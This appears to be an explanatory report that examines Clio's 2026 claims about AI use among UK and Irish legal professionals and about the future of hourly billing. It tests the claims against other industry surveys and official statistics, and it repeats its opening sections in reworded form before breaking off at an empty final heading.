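# Clio's finding that about 90% of UK and Irish legal professionals use AI, and what it means for billing by the hour

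## What did Clio report about lawyers and AI in the UK and Ireland?

Clio is a Canadian company that sells software to law firms. According to news coverage in 2026, it claimed that about 90% of legal professionals in the UK and Ireland use artificial intelligence (AI), that billable hours there (the hours of work a firm can charge to a client) could fall by up to 44%, and that firms there are rethinking how they bill.

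The 90% figure is rounded from April 2026, when Clio (2026) announced in a press release that 89% of legal professionals use AI tools "in some capacity". The 44% figure dates from October 2026 and is known only second-hand, from reporting that attributes it to Clio. Clio's own October statement has not been found, so its exact wording and calculations are unknown. The claim about billing has support from both months. Clio reported in April that fixed prices had become more common than hourly charges, and the October reporting mentioned the 44% alongside firms reconsidering how they charge.

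### The company and its interest

Clio's core product is practice management software, which law firms use to keep client files, time records and invoices. The company is a partner of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales. The Law Society's article *How mid-sized law firms can adapt and thrive* discloses the partnership in a notice advertising Clio's software for "clients, cases, billing, payments and more". Clio says it has hundreds of thousands of users in more than 130 countries. Its headquarters for Europe, the Middle East and Africa have been in Dublin for more than a decade, according to *Irish firms look for efficiency beyond early AI experiments*, a sponsored article by Sarah Murphy, Clio's general manager for international business.

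AI is now central to what Clio sells. Clio Work connects a firm's case files to a large library of legal sources, so lawyers can research a point and work on the documents in one place. In January, the Law Society of Ireland's *Legal-tech firm Clio’s Dublin roadshow* (2026) described it as just launched in Ireland. In August, *Clio hires legal tech veteran to overhaul backlogged courts* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reported that the company was moving into AI for courts and judges. *Lawyers often slow to adopt new tech because they ‘ask hard questions’* (Mach, 2026) reported that at Clio's annual conference in Boston in October, founder and chief executive Jack Newton presented an AI assistant that works across the whole platform. Clio also changed its branding at the conference, a change that *Legal tech giant undergoes major refresh* (Taylor, 2026) presented as its evolution into a global legal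 AI business.

Clio gains if lawyers believe that their competitors already use AI. The 89% figure supports that belief, but Clio probably benefits more from another figure in the same press release, which is that only 27% of firms have embedded AI widely across their organisation. A firm that reads both would conclude that it has probably bought some AI already and is probably using it badly. Clio recommends replacing scattered tools with a connected way of working, and it sells a connected platform. The web page that presents the findings also has a "Get a demo" link. Clio repeated the findings in *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026*, an article it supplied to the news site Legal Futures as one of the site's commercial associates.

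The figures may still be right. Clio says its data covers tens of thousands of law firms, and few university researchers could expect to get billing records on that scale. But Clio benefits if people believe any of the three claims, which is a good reason to test each one against evidence from people who don't sell software.

### How law firms charge

In legal work, a matter is one piece of work for one client, such as a house purchase or a lawsuit. Under hourly billing, fee earners (the partners, other solicitors, trainees and paralegals whose time the firm charges to clients) record the time they spend on each matter, traditionally in six-minute units. The firm multiplies each person's recorded time by their hourly rate and bills the client for the total. Rates often follow seniority more than skill, a complaint made in the journal of the Law Society of Scotland. An hour of routine form-filling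 also costs the client as much as an hour of the same lawyer's best advice.

A fixed fee, or flat fee, is a price agreed in advance for a legal matter or a stage of it, however long the work takes. The client knows the bill beforehand, and the firm bears the risk that the work runs longer than expected.

Law firms also use billable hours to assess their lawyers. Most of the top firms in the City of London set their lawyers targets ranging from 1,800 to more than 2,000 hours a year, according to City AM's *The slow death of billable hours at law firms*. Over roughly 230 working days, 1,800 hours is nearly eight recorded hours a day. Nick Woolf, a partner at the firm Woolf&Co, told the newspaper that firms still use the billable hour internally to gauge performance and profitability, even as fixed fees become more common among clients.

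When a firm bills by the hour, using AI to finish a task faster can reduce what the firm earns from it. In *David v Goliath* (Corcoran, 2026), Michelle Daly of LEAP, a software company that competes with Clio, says her product's price of about €140 a month equals half a billable hour at most Irish firms, which implies an hourly rate of around €280. At that rate, a five-hour task would bring in €1,400. If AI cut the task to one hour, the bill would drop to €280. Clio uses the same five-to-one ratio in a passage in Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*, and calls the result an 80% discount for the client.

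The firm could try to escape in several ways. Billing the old five hours is the crudest, and the Law Society has told solicitors not to do it: firms that charge by time should not bill for the time a task would have taken without AI, as Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, reported in October. Raising the rate works on paper, but our firm would need €1,400 an hour to stand still. It could fill the four free hours with other paying work, if there is enough of it. Or it could quote a fixed fee of €1,400 at the start and keep the whole sum when the task takes an hour. (If the task took eight hours instead, the same fee would work out at €175 an hour, which is why firms have to estimate well before they quote.)

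Newton told the Law Gazette, the trade paper for solicitors, that AI's time savings cannot coexist with hourly billing, and that the legal profession is "almost the only one that explicitly rewards inefficiency". His example was a five-hour task that now takes five minutes. His claim seems too strong, because a firm with clients waiting loses nothing if it spends the saved hours on their matters. In Clio's April survey, 78% of the active AI users said that AI lets them handle more work. Newton's argument applies most to firms that are short of clients.

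Newton's argument is also a sales argument, because a firm on fixed fees has much more reason to buy software that shortens its hours than a firm that bills by the hour. Clio's *Will AI Mean the Death of the Billable Hour in Legal?* advises firms to move to flat fees so that they keep the value of their efficiency. That may well be sound advice, but it would also enlarge the market for Clio's products.

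### Who counts as a legal professional

"Legal professional" is not a protected title. Most lawyers in the UK and Ireland are solicitors, who advise clients and run their matters. Barristers, called advocates in Scotland, specialise in arguing cases in court and giving expert opinions. Trainees, paralegals and administrative staff work alongside them. Clio's *The 2026 Legal Insights Report* (2026), the web page for the April study, describes the 513 professionals surveyed as "practising lawyers and legal staff", so the 89% covers a wider group than lawyers. Nicholl (2026), writing for the careers site LawCareers.Net, missed this distinction and gave the figure as 89% of lawyers.

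The UK and Ireland have four legal jurisdictions (England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland, and Ireland), each with its own legal profession, courts and regulators. The Solicitors Regulation Authority oversees solicitors in England and Wales, and the law societies of Scotland and Northern Ireland oversee those in their jurisdictions. In Ireland, the Law Society of Ireland shares this work with the Legal Services Regulatory Authority. LEAP counts 12,175 practising solicitors and 3,071 barristers in Ireland, far fewer than in England and Wales. A single percentage for the whole region may therefore not describe any one jurisdiction very well. Guidance such as the Law Society of England and Wales's on billing for AI-assisted work also does not apply in the other three jurisdictions.

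### April 2026: the 89% and four findings

Clio published its first UK and Ireland Legal Insights Report in early April. New Law Journal's *Small firms 'most agile' in AI adoption* (2026), dated 15 April, reports that it came out the previous week. The study combined the survey of legal professionals with one of 500 members of the public. Clio's press release puts the share using AI at 89%, a figure the Law Gazette repeated. Clio's web page for the report puts it at 88% and doesn't explain the difference, which hardly matters for a claim of "about 90%". The release's statement that 70% had made the shift within the past year matters more, because it would mean that most users are very new to AI.

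Clio put four findings at the head of the release, and the AI figure was not itself one of them.

1. **Technology has moved from adoption to execution.** Clio means that nearly everyone now has AI tools, and that firms differ in whether they have built them into their ordinary work. The 27% of firms with AI embedded widely is the main support for this. Some 37% of legal professionals named fitting new tools into existing workflows as their leading barrier, with a higher share in mid-market firms (40%) than in smaller practices (23%).
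2. **Governance gaps create risk.** Seventeen per cent of firms have no formal AI policy although they allow or encourage its use. And while 81% of firms say they tell clients about AI at least occasionally, only 7% of clients recall a lawyer volunteering it.
3. **Clients weigh reputation, experience and communication alongside price.** The release offers no percentages for this one.
4. **Fixed-fee billing is now the dominant pricing model.** Fixed or flat fees account for 53% of matters and hourly billing for 32%, which leaves 15% for other arrangements.

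In the first finding, the 89% counts people and the 27% counts firms, so subtracting one from the other would not give the share of "shallow" users. Clio's web page presents both figures as if they described individuals, stating that 88% of legal professionals use AI and that "only 27% have embedded it into their daily workflows".

The fourth finding bears most directly on the billable hour. Clio wrote that hourly billing "has fallen to just 32%", but the release gives no earlier figure for comparison, and the report is a first edition, so there is no previous one to check. The percentages are also shares of matters, not of fees. A routine house purchase at a fixed price counts as much as a two-year lawsuit billed by the hour, so hourly work could be a third of matters and still bring in well over a third of fees. Even so, if Clio's count is roughly right, most matters in the region already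 have a price that does not fall when the work is done faster.

The headline findings include no forecast of how far billable hours might fall, but Clio had been predicting trouble for hourly billing for some time. Legal Futures' *Small law firms embracing AI as they move away from hourly billing* covered an earlier round of UK research, in which Newton said that AI "might finally be the death knell for the billable hour" and 54% of solicitors expected fixed fees to become more common.

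### October 2026: the 44% and a different report

The 44% figure does not appear in the April press release, on Clio's web page for the UK and Ireland report, or on its web page for the research it published in October. Without the original statement, it is unclear whether the figure refers to the UK and Ireland or to another market, or over what period the fall might happen. The words "could" and "up to" indicate that it is an upper limit on a possible fall, not a measure of hours that firms have already lost.

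The claim that firms are rethinking their charges is easier to support, because people outside Clio were making it in the same month. On 15 October Harris-Davison (2026), in *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI*, reported that firms were struggling to decide how to charge as corporate clients moved work to their own in-house lawyers and equipped them with AI. Helen Drayton, chief executive of the firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, gave an example in which AI adds to the lawyer's work. Clients arrive at meetings with an AI-generated strategy, and the lawyer must then spend time arguing them out of it. "How do you decide how to charge for that?" she asked.

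Clio's other October publication, the Legal Trends Report, is separate from the April report. It is an annual study, more than a decade old, and Newton launched the October edition at the Boston conference. Mach says it is based on surveys of US consumers and legal professionals. Eriksson (2026), in *Rapport*, an article in the Swedish legal daily Dagens Juridik, says it also draws on interviews and data from Clio's own systems. The report mainly covers American practice and contains neither the 89% figure nor a survey of British or Irish lawyers.

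## What did Clio report about lawyers and AI in the UK and Ireland?

Clio is a Canadian company that sells software to law firms. According to news coverage in 2026, Clio reported that in the UK and Ireland, about 90% of legal professionals use artificial intelligence (AI), billable hours (the hours of work a firm can charge to a client) could fall by up to 44%, and firms are rethinking how they bill.

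The evidence for these claims is uneven. The 90% figure is rounded up from an April 2026 press release, in which Clio (2026) said that 89% of legal professionals use AI tools "in some capacity". The 44% figure dates from October 2026, and the only evidence for it is second-hand reporting that attributes it to Clio. Clio's own October statement has not been found, so its exact wording and how it calculated the figure are unknown. The claim about billing has support from both months. Clio reported in April that fixed prices had become more common than hourly charges, and the October reporting presented the 44% figure alongside the claim that firms were reconsidering how they charge.

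### The company and its interest

Clio mainly sells practice management software, which law firms use to keep client files, time records and invoices. *How mid-sized law firms can adapt and thrive*, an article from the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, includes a notice that advertises Clio's software and discloses that the company is a Law Society partner. Clio says it has hundreds of thousands of users in more than 130 countries. Sarah Murphy, its general manager for international business, writes in the sponsored article *Irish firms look for efficiency beyond early AI experiments* that the company's headquarters for Europe, the Middle East and Africa have been in Dublin for more than a decade.

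AI is now at the centre of what Clio sells. Its product Clio Work connects a firm's case files to a large library of legal sources, so lawyers can research and work on documents in one place. The Law Society of Ireland's *Legal-tech firm Clio’s Dublin roadshow* (2026) reported in January that it had just launched in Ireland. In August, Harris-Davison's *Clio hires legal tech veteran to overhaul backlogged courts* (2026) reported that the company was moving into AI for courts and judges. At Clio's annual conference in Boston in October, founder and chief executive Jack Newton presented an AI assistant that works across the whole platform (Mach, *Lawyers often slow to adopt new tech because they ‘ask hard questions’*, 2026). Clio also rebranded at the conference, which Taylor's *Legal tech giant undergoes major refresh* (2026) presented as its evolution into a global legal AI business.

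Clio gains if lawyers believe that their competitors already use AI. The 89% figure supports that belief, but Clio probably benefits more from another finding in the same press release, that only 27% of firms have embedded AI widely across their organisation. A managing partner who reads both may well conclude that their firm already has AI and is using it badly. Clio recommends replacing scattered tools with a connected way of working, and it sells a connected platform. The web page that presents the findings also has a "Get a demo" link. Clio repeated the findings in *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026*, an article it supplied to the news site Legal Futures as an associate of the site.

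The figures could still be right. Clio says its data cover tens of thousands of law firms, and few university researchers could get billing records on that scale. But all three claims serve the company's commercial interest, which is a good reason to test each one against evidence from people who don't sell software.

### How law firms charge

To lawyers, a matter is one piece of work for one client, such as a house purchase or a lawsuit. Under hourly billing, fee earners (the partners, other solicitors, trainees and paralegals whose time the firm charges to clients) record the time they spend on each matter, traditionally in six-minute units. The firm multiplies each person's recorded time by their hourly rate and bills the client for the total. Rates often depend more on seniority than on competence, a practice criticised in an article from the Law Society of Scotland. An hour of routine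 form-filling costs the client as much as an hour of the same lawyer's best advice.

A fixed fee, or flat fee, is a price that the firm and client agree on in advance for a matter or a stage of it, however long the work takes. The firm bears the risk that the work takes longer than expected.

Law firms also use hours to measure their lawyers, so a firm can keep counting hours after it stops quoting hourly prices. Most of the top firms in the City of London set their lawyers targets ranging from 1,800 to more than 2,000 hours a year, according to *The slow death of billable hours at law firms*, a column in the business newspaper City AM. A target of 1,800 hours works out to nearly eight recorded hours a day over roughly 230 working days. Nick Woolf, a partner at Woolf&Co, told the newspaper that firms still use the billable hour internally to gauge performance and profitability even as fixed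 fees spread.

When a firm bills by the hour, saving time with AI can reduce what it earns from a task. Michelle Daly of LEAP, a rival software company, told Corcoran (2026), in *David v Goliath*, that her product's price of about €140 a month equals half a billable hour at most firms, which implies an hourly rate in Ireland of around €280. At that rate, a five-hour task brings in €1,400. If AI cuts the task to one hour, the bill drops to €280. Clio uses the same five-to-one ratio in a passage in Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*, and calls the result an 80% discount for the client.

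The firm could try to escape in several ways. Billing the old five hours is the crudest, and the Law Society has told solicitors not to do it: firms that charge by time should not bill for the time a task would have taken without AI, as Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, reported in October. Raising the rate works on paper, but the firm would need €1,400 an hour to stand still. It could fill the four free hours with other paying work, if there is enough of it. Or it could quote a fixed fee of €1,400 at the start and keep the whole sum when the task takes an hour. (If the task took eight hours instead, the same fee would work out at €175 an hour, which is why firms have to estimate well before they quote.)

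Newton goes further. In comments reported by the Law Gazette, he argued that AI's time savings cannot coexist with hourly billing, and that the legal profession is "almost the only one that explicitly rewards inefficiency". He gave the example of a five-hour task that now takes five minutes. His claim that hourly billing cannot survive these savings seems too strong, and applies most to firms that are short of clients. A firm with a queue of clients loses nothing when each matter takes fewer hours, because it can bill the freed hours to the next matter. In Clio's April survey, 78% of active AI users said they could handle more work.

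Clio's *Will AI Mean the Death of the Billable Hour in Legal?* advises firms to move to flat fees so that they capture the full value of their services. That may well be sound advice, but following it would also enlarge the market for Clio's products, because firms on fixed fees have a much stronger reason to buy software that saves time than firms that bill by the hour.

### Who counts as a legal professional

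Clio's 89% figure for AI use covers a wider group than lawyers. *The 2026 Legal Insights Report* (2026), the web page for the April study, describes the 513 professionals surveyed as "practising lawyers and legal staff", but Nicholl (2026), writing for the careers site LawCareers.Net, gave the figure as 89% of lawyers. "Legal professional" is not a protected title. Most lawyers in the UK and Ireland are solicitors, who advise clients and run their matters. Barristers, called advocates in Scotland, specialise in arguing cases in court and giving expert opinions. Trainees, paralegals and administrative staff work alongside them.

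England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and Ireland are four separate jurisdictions with their own courts and legal regulators. The Solicitors Regulation Authority oversees solicitors in England and Wales, and the law societies of Scotland and Northern Ireland oversee solicitors there. In Ireland, the Law Society shares this role with the Legal Services Regulatory Authority. Ireland has 12,175 practising solicitors and 3,071 barristers, according to LEAP, far fewer than England and Wales. A single percentage for the UK and Ireland may therefore not describe any one jurisdiction very well. The Law Society of England and Wales has guidance on billing for AI-assisted work, but it does not bind lawyers in Scotland, Northern Ireland or Ireland.

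### April 2026: the 89% and four findings

Clio published its first UK and Ireland Legal Insights Report in early April, a week before New Law Journal's *Small firms 'most agile' in AI adoption* (15 April 2026), according to that article. The study combined a survey of legal professionals with another of 500 members of the public. The press release puts the share of legal professionals using AI at 89%, a figure the Law Gazette repeated, while Clio's web page for the report gives 88% without explaining the difference. Either figure is consistent with "about 90%". More importantly, according to the release, 70% had started using AI within the past year, which would make most users very new to it.

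Clio opened its release with four findings, which did not include the 89% figure. The first was that technology has "moved from adoption to execution", meaning that nearly everyone now has AI tools but firms differ in whether they have built them into their ordinary work. The main support for this is that 27% of firms have embedded AI widely. Fitting new tools into existing workflows was the leading barrier named by 37% of legal professionals, and the share was higher in mid-market firms (40%) than in smaller practices (23%). The 27% is a share of firms, not of people like the 89%, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of shallow users. Clio blurs this difference on its web page, where it writes that 88% of legal professionals use AI and that "only 27% have embedded it into their daily workflows", as though both figures described individuals.

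Clio found that 17% of firms allow or even encourage the use of AI but have no formal policy on it. While 81% of firms say they tell clients about AI at least occasionally, only 7% of clients recall a lawyer volunteering this information. Clio also reported that clients consider reputation, experience and communication alongside price when they choose a lawyer, though the release gives no percentages for this.

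Clio also reported that fixed-fee billing is now the dominant pricing model in the region. Fixed or flat fees account for 53% of matters, hourly billing for 32%, and other arrangements for the remaining 15%. Clio wrote that hourly billing "has fallen to just 32%", but the release gives no earlier figure, and this is the report's first edition. The percentages also count matters rather than money, so a routine fixed-price house purchase counts as much as a two-year lawsuit billed by the hour. Hourly work could therefore still bring in well over a third of fees. Even so, if Clio's count is roughly right, most matters in the region already have a price that does not fall when the work is done faster.

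The April release doesn't forecast how far billable hours might fall, but Clio had been predicting trouble for hourly billing for some time. Legal Futures' *Small law firms embracing AI as they move away from hourly billing* covered an earlier round of UK research, in which Newton said that AI "might finally be the death knell for the billable hour" and 54% of solicitors expected fixed fees to become more common.

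### October 2026: the 44% and a different report

The 44% figure does not appear in the April press release, on Clio's web page for the UK and Ireland report, or on its web page for the separate research it launched in October. Without the original statement, it is unclear whether the figure refers to the UK and Ireland or to another market, or over what period the fall might happen. The words "could" and "up to" indicate that 44% is the upper limit of a possible fall, not a measure of hours that firms have already lost.

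The claim that firms are rethinking how they charge is easier to support, because people outside Clio were making it in the same month. On 15 October, *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reported that firms were struggling to decide how to charge as corporate clients gave more work to their own in-house lawyers and to AI tools. Helen Drayton, chief executive of the firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, described clients who bring an AI-generated strategy to meetings, which gives the lawyer the extra work of advising against it. "How do you decide how to charge for that?" she asked.

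Clio's other October publication, the Legal Trends Report, is easy to confuse with the April report. It is a separate series, more than a decade old, and Newton unveiled the 2026 edition at the Boston conference. Mach says it is based on surveys of US consumers and legal professionals. Eriksson (2026), in *Rapport*, an article in the Swedish legal daily Dagens Juridik, says it also draws on interviews and Clio's own data. The report mainly covers American practice, and its numbers are not findings about the UK or Ireland.

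In contrast to the 44%, Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) shows lawyers recording a growing share of the working day as billable, and Eriksson's headline was that AI leads to more billable hours. Both could be true, since hours may have risen so far and could still fall later. But Clio's own records don't support reading the 44% as a decline already under way.

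## How reliable is the figure of about 90%?

Most legal professionals in the UK probably use AI at least occasionally. The 2026 surveys suggest as much, though companies that sell AI to lawyers are behind several of them. There is much less reason to trust the exact figure of 89%. Clio has published little about how it ran its survey, and it probably found its respondents in a way that would tend to raise the figure.

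### What Clio has published about the survey

The 89% comes only from the 513 lawyers and legal staff surveyed, not from the 500 members of the public. Clio published the findings on 7 April 2026. Its press release, *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain* (2026), and its web page for the report list the survey topics but not the wording of the AI question. Both also leave out who did the polling and when, how the pollsters found respondents, how large the respondents' firms were, and how many respondents worked in Ireland. The full report may have a note on method.

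Clio has been more open about how it conducted other surveys. It credits YouGov with the research for *The 2026 State of Legal Tech Report* (2026), which drew on more than 2,000 practising lawyers. Croft (2025) reports in *Australian firms outpacing global counterparts in AI use* that most respondents to Clio's 2025 Legal Trends Report, which covered several countries, came from independent research panels. Clio probably recruited for the April survey in the same way. Croft also reports that Australia, at 98%, was ahead of the UK and Ireland in AI use, so Clio had a figure for the UK and Ireland by November 2025. If the April report reuses those interviews, the 89% was at least five months old when Clio announced it.

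Small practices may well have been a minority of the sample, which would raise the 89% figure if they use less AI. Workflow integration was named as the leading barrier by 37% of respondents overall, 40% of those in mid-market firms and 23% of those in smaller practices. If all respondents belonged to one of those two groups, about 82% must have worked at mid-market firms for the overall share to be 37%. A third group of large firms would change that estimate.

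Clio's figures of 88% and 89% could differ because of a single respondent. Out of 513 people, 454 users round to 88% and 455 round to 89%.

### Sampling error and the larger errors

If Clio had drawn its 513 respondents at random from all legal professionals in the region, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 513), or about 2.7 percentage points. The true share would then very probably lie between 86% and 92%.

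A research panel, though, is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually online and for small payments, rather than a random sample. The polling company picks out those who say they work in law. Lawyers who join online panels may be more comfortable with software than lawyers who don't, and some panel members will skip a survey about technology if the subject bores them. The formula above doesn't account for any of this.

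The figure could be well above the true rate if AI users were more likely than non-users to complete the survey. For example, if 80% of legal professionals use AI and users were twice as likely to respond, the survey would receive 160 responses from users for every 20 from non-users, which gives 160 ÷ 180, or 89%. If users were three times as likely to respond, a true rate of 73% would give the same result. Nobody outside Clio can tell whether anything like this happened, but if it did, a larger sample would not correct it.

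People may also misreport their AI use, which could distort the 89% in either direction. Some lawyers may overstate it to avoid looking behind the times. Others have a reason to hide it, because their firm has not approved the tools they use. *Unapproved AI use in UK law firms exposed after landmark ruling* (2026), from the software supplier Access Legal, reports that 59% of fee earners admitted using AI tools that their firm had not approved for client work, based on a Censuswide poll of 200 UK legal professionals. Clio's own figures are consistent with unapproved use, since Nicholl reports that only 72% of firms in the April survey allow AI.

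The figure includes anyone who uses AI "in some capacity", which covers both a solicitor who runs every contract through a specialist tool and a receptionist who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email twice a year. Clio doesn't say whether reading the AI summary at the top of a search page counts. A figure near 90% is not very surprising with a definition this loose, and it is little guide to how much of a firm's work involves AI.

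### The 96% from 2024

Clio has reported a higher figure before. Its *How UK Law Firms Are Adapting to AI and Technology* stated that 96% of UK law firms "now integrate AI into their operations", based on a Censuswide poll of 500 solicitors at UK law firms between 27 and 30 September 2024. Legal Futures more carefully reported that 96% of the solicitors said their firm had adopted AI in some way, and that 82% of those polled worked at firms with 20 lawyers or fewer.

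The drop from 96% in 2024 to 89% in 2026 does not necessarily mean that AI use fell. Solicitors answered for their firms in 2024, while people answered for themselves in 2026. In a firm of ten where six people use AI, all ten could truthfully say the firm has adopted it, but only six could say they use it themselves. The 2026 survey also included support staff and Ireland.

A fairer comparison is the share of firms with AI in wide use, since both surveys have a firm-level figure for it. In 2024, 56% of the solicitors whose firms had adopted AI called its use widespread or universal, which is about 54% of everyone polled. The equivalent in April 2026 was 27%. Law firms are very unlikely to have halved their use of AI in those 18 months. Either the two surveys differ too much to compare, or one of them is very inaccurate, probably the 2024 one.

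Other surveys from the same weeks produced much lower figures. LexisNexis' *Small law firms turn to AI to increase efficiency* reports a September 2024 survey of more than 800 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland, in which 41% of lawyers at small firms used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that write text or make images) for work, up from 13% in July 2023. LexisNexis sells legal research tools with AI in them, so it had no obvious reason to understate the figure. The Law Society Gazette's *AI and Technology Survey* (2024), which the printer company Canon sponsored, had 128 responses from the magazine's reader panel in August and September, 58% of them from private practice. Nearly half had used AI to digitise or automate activities in the previous 12 months, according to Practice Source's *UK Law Society Gazette Survey on AI is Published*.

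The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, found even lower adoption. For its *Sole practitioners' and small firms' use of technology and innovation* (2025), the research agency Thinks Insight & Strategy surveyed 138 small firms, and 14% had adopted AI. The regulator's summary gives 12% for generative AI. In Clio's 2024 poll, at least about 95% of solicitors at firms with 20 lawyers or fewer must have said they used AI, even if every solicitor at a larger firm did.

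Some of that gap comes from definitions. The regulator counted only firms with four or fewer partners and turnover of £400,000 or less, and a sole practitioner may not think of occasional ChatGPT use as adopting a technology. Chance explains little, because the margin of error on the 14% would be about six percentage points. Definitions alone are unlikely to explain the rest of the difference between 14% and 95%.

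Clio's North American numbers show a similar pattern, rising from 19% of legal professionals in 2023 to 79% in 2024, as National Magazine's *AI use skyrocketing at North American law firms* (2024) reported. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) put AI use among the state's attorneys at 30% in 2024 and 62% in 2026. The Texas figures cover only attorneys in one state, but the 49-point gap in 2024 suggests that Clio's surveys tend to produce high figures.

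### The 70% who started within a year

Clio's statement that 70% "made that shift within the past year" allows a rough check because it implies how many people used AI before then, but it can be read in two ways. If 70% of everyone surveyed started within the past year, only 19% (89 minus 70) were already using AI. If Clio meant 70% of users, the newcomers are 62% of everyone surveyed and the earlier users are 27%. The Law Gazette and Nicholl repeated the 70% without clarifying which reading is correct.

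On either reading, no more than about 27% of legal professionals had been using AI for longer than a year. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 poll, in which 96% of solicitors worked at a firm that had adopted AI and more than half at a firm where its use was widespread. Both could be true only if firms had bought a lot of AI that few of their staff used. Part of the explanation may be that people tend to recall events as more recent than they were. Some respondents may also have counted from when they started using a newer tool.

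A large Irish survey fits the 70% better than the 2024 poll does. *Back to the Future II*, an article by the director general of the Law Society of Ireland (Garrett, 2025), reports that 45% of the more than 1,660 practising solicitors who responded had never used AI. The Society's *New Developments in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds that 69% rarely or never used it in their work. That leaves 31% who used it more than rarely in 2025, not far above the 19% to 27% implied by Clio's figures.

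But if Clio's 70% is right, the share of legal professionals using AI more than tripled in about a year. In Texas, the share took two years to double. Growth as fast as Clio's is possible, given how quickly the tools improved, but growth would also appear this fast if the 89% were too high.

### Other surveys from 2026

The figure closest to Clio's comes from LexisNexis, which also sells AI. Its *Scaling up* found that 94% of 543 UK legal professionals used AI in mid-2026. The respondents included barristers, in-house lawyers and academics, so the survey covers a broader group than law firm staff. The question also seems to have been narrower than Clio's, since Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* (2026) describes the 94% as people who use AI "for legal work". Only 34% used it daily.

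Surveys that ask about more than occasional use get much lower figures. The 2026 Profitability in Law report, which covered 700 legal professionals in six countries, found that 31% of UK respondents used AI daily or as a core part of their work and another 31% used it regularly, according to MSP Channel's *UK law firms report higher AI usage and operational gains*. In Thomson Reuters' *State of the UK Legal Market 2026* (2026), 35% of respondents from UK law firms said their organisation used AI throughout, compared with 53% from corporate legal teams.

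| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Futures, on Clio's poll | September 2024 | 500 UK solicitors | Their firm has adopted AI in some way | 96% |
| LexisNexis | September 2024 | Lawyers at small firms, UK and Ireland | Uses generative AI for work | 41% |
| Practice Source, on the Gazette's panel | August–September 2024 | 128 readers | Used AI to digitise or automate activities in the past year | Nearly half |
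| Solicitors Regulation Authority | Published June 2025 | 138 small firms, England and Wales | The firm has adopted AI | 14% |
| Garrett | 2025 | Over 1,660 Irish solicitors | Has ever used AI | 55% |
| Clio | Published April 2026 | 513 lawyers and legal staff, UK and Ireland | Uses AI in some capacity | 89% |
| MSP Channel | 2026 | UK legal professionals | Uses AI regularly or daily | 62% |
| Thomson Reuters | Published May 2026 | UK law firm respondents | AI use across the organisation | 35% |
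| LexisNexis | Mid-2026 | 543 UK legal professionals | Uses AI | 94% |

The 2026 figures could all be right if about nine in ten legal professionals use AI at least sometimes, about six in ten use it regularly and about a third use it every day. The nine-in-ten figure is the least reliable, because both estimates of it come from companies that sell AI to lawyers. If both surveys attracted too many AI enthusiasts, their estimates would agree but both be too high.

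### Official statistics

Government statisticians, who have no product to sell, report far lower figures, but they mostly count businesses rather than individuals. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026. The share was 28% for businesses with fewer than ten employees and 49% for those with 250 or more. When the ONS asked working people, 55% said they used AI for work or education. The ONS suggests that employees may be using the tools on their own, without their employer counting it as business use.

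The result also depends on who is asked. The ONS cites research based on surveys of senior executives, which found AI in use at 71% of UK firms, about double the figure from the ONS's own survey. Only 26.7% of the businesses approached for the ONS survey responded, or 38,637 in all. Unlike Clio, though, the ONS publishes its response rate and its questions, and it weights the answers to make up for some groups replying more than others.

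*AI Adoption Research* (2026), a stricter survey by the government's technology department (DSIT), found that only 16% of businesses used AI, or 23% in business services and administration. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and asked to speak to the person in charge of technology. DSIT warns that this method misses AI that staff use without approval. Even in businesses that had adopted AI, on average only 30% of staff used it.

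None of these figures is specific to law, where AI use is probably higher than in the average business because so much of the work is reading and writing. The nearest published category is professional and business services, where 43.4% of firms used AI in December 2025, up from 31.4% a year earlier (Sayed, 2026, *AI Adoption Plan*, a report for the UK government). Another government study, *Business data use and productivity study (wave 2)*, gives 56% for professional, scientific and technical firms, but covers only businesses that handle digital data. In reply to a freedom of information request, the ONS released a spreadsheet of how many businesses in several industries, including solicitors' firms, had responded to its survey and how many used AI (*FOI reference*, 2026). Those are raw counts, so they would not give a properly weighted rate for the profession.

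Official bodies have also repeated Clio's numbers, which can make the numbers look better established than they are. Sayed cites the 96% as evidence of rapid adoption in UK law firms, in the same document as the 43.4%. The Law Society of Northern Ireland's *New AI guidance provides support for solicitors in Northern Ireland* describes the 89% as "research published" and says it covers Northern Ireland. Neither body had checked Clio's figures with its own survey. Clio has published no separate result for Northern Ireland. If 50 of the 513 respondents worked there, the margin of error on their answers would be about nine points even with a random sample.

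### Is there a separate figure for Ireland?

Of these surveys, only the Law Society of Ireland's 2025 survey gives a separate adoption rate for Irish solicitors. Its respondents, more than three times as many as Clio's, amount to about 14% of the country's practising solicitors. It has the usual weakness that people chose whether to reply. Garrett reports that only 11% of respondents used AI weekly and 5% every other day, though 78% expected to use it more over the next five years.

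That survey is now well over a year old, and little newer data is available. LEAP told Corcoran that around half of its 500 client firms regularly use its AI tools. LEAP's clients already pay for software that includes AI, so the rate for all Irish firms may be lower. However, some of the clients that don't regularly use LEAP's AI tools could be using ChatGPT instead.

Irish figures for small businesses also show how much an estimate of AI use can depend on the survey. The Central Statistics Office's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 17.2% of small enterprises and 20.2% of all enterprises used AI in 2025. It described this as use "in some capacity", as Clio did. That August, the business lobby group Ibec published a poll of small businesses in Ireland under the headline *9 out of 10 Small Businesses Use AI tools* (2025).

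The Irish rate could therefore be much lower than Clio's combined figure of 89%. If one respondent in ten worked in Ireland and only 60% of them used AI, a UK rate of 92% would still give a combined figure of 89%.

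## What do lawyers use AI for, and how far do they rely on it?

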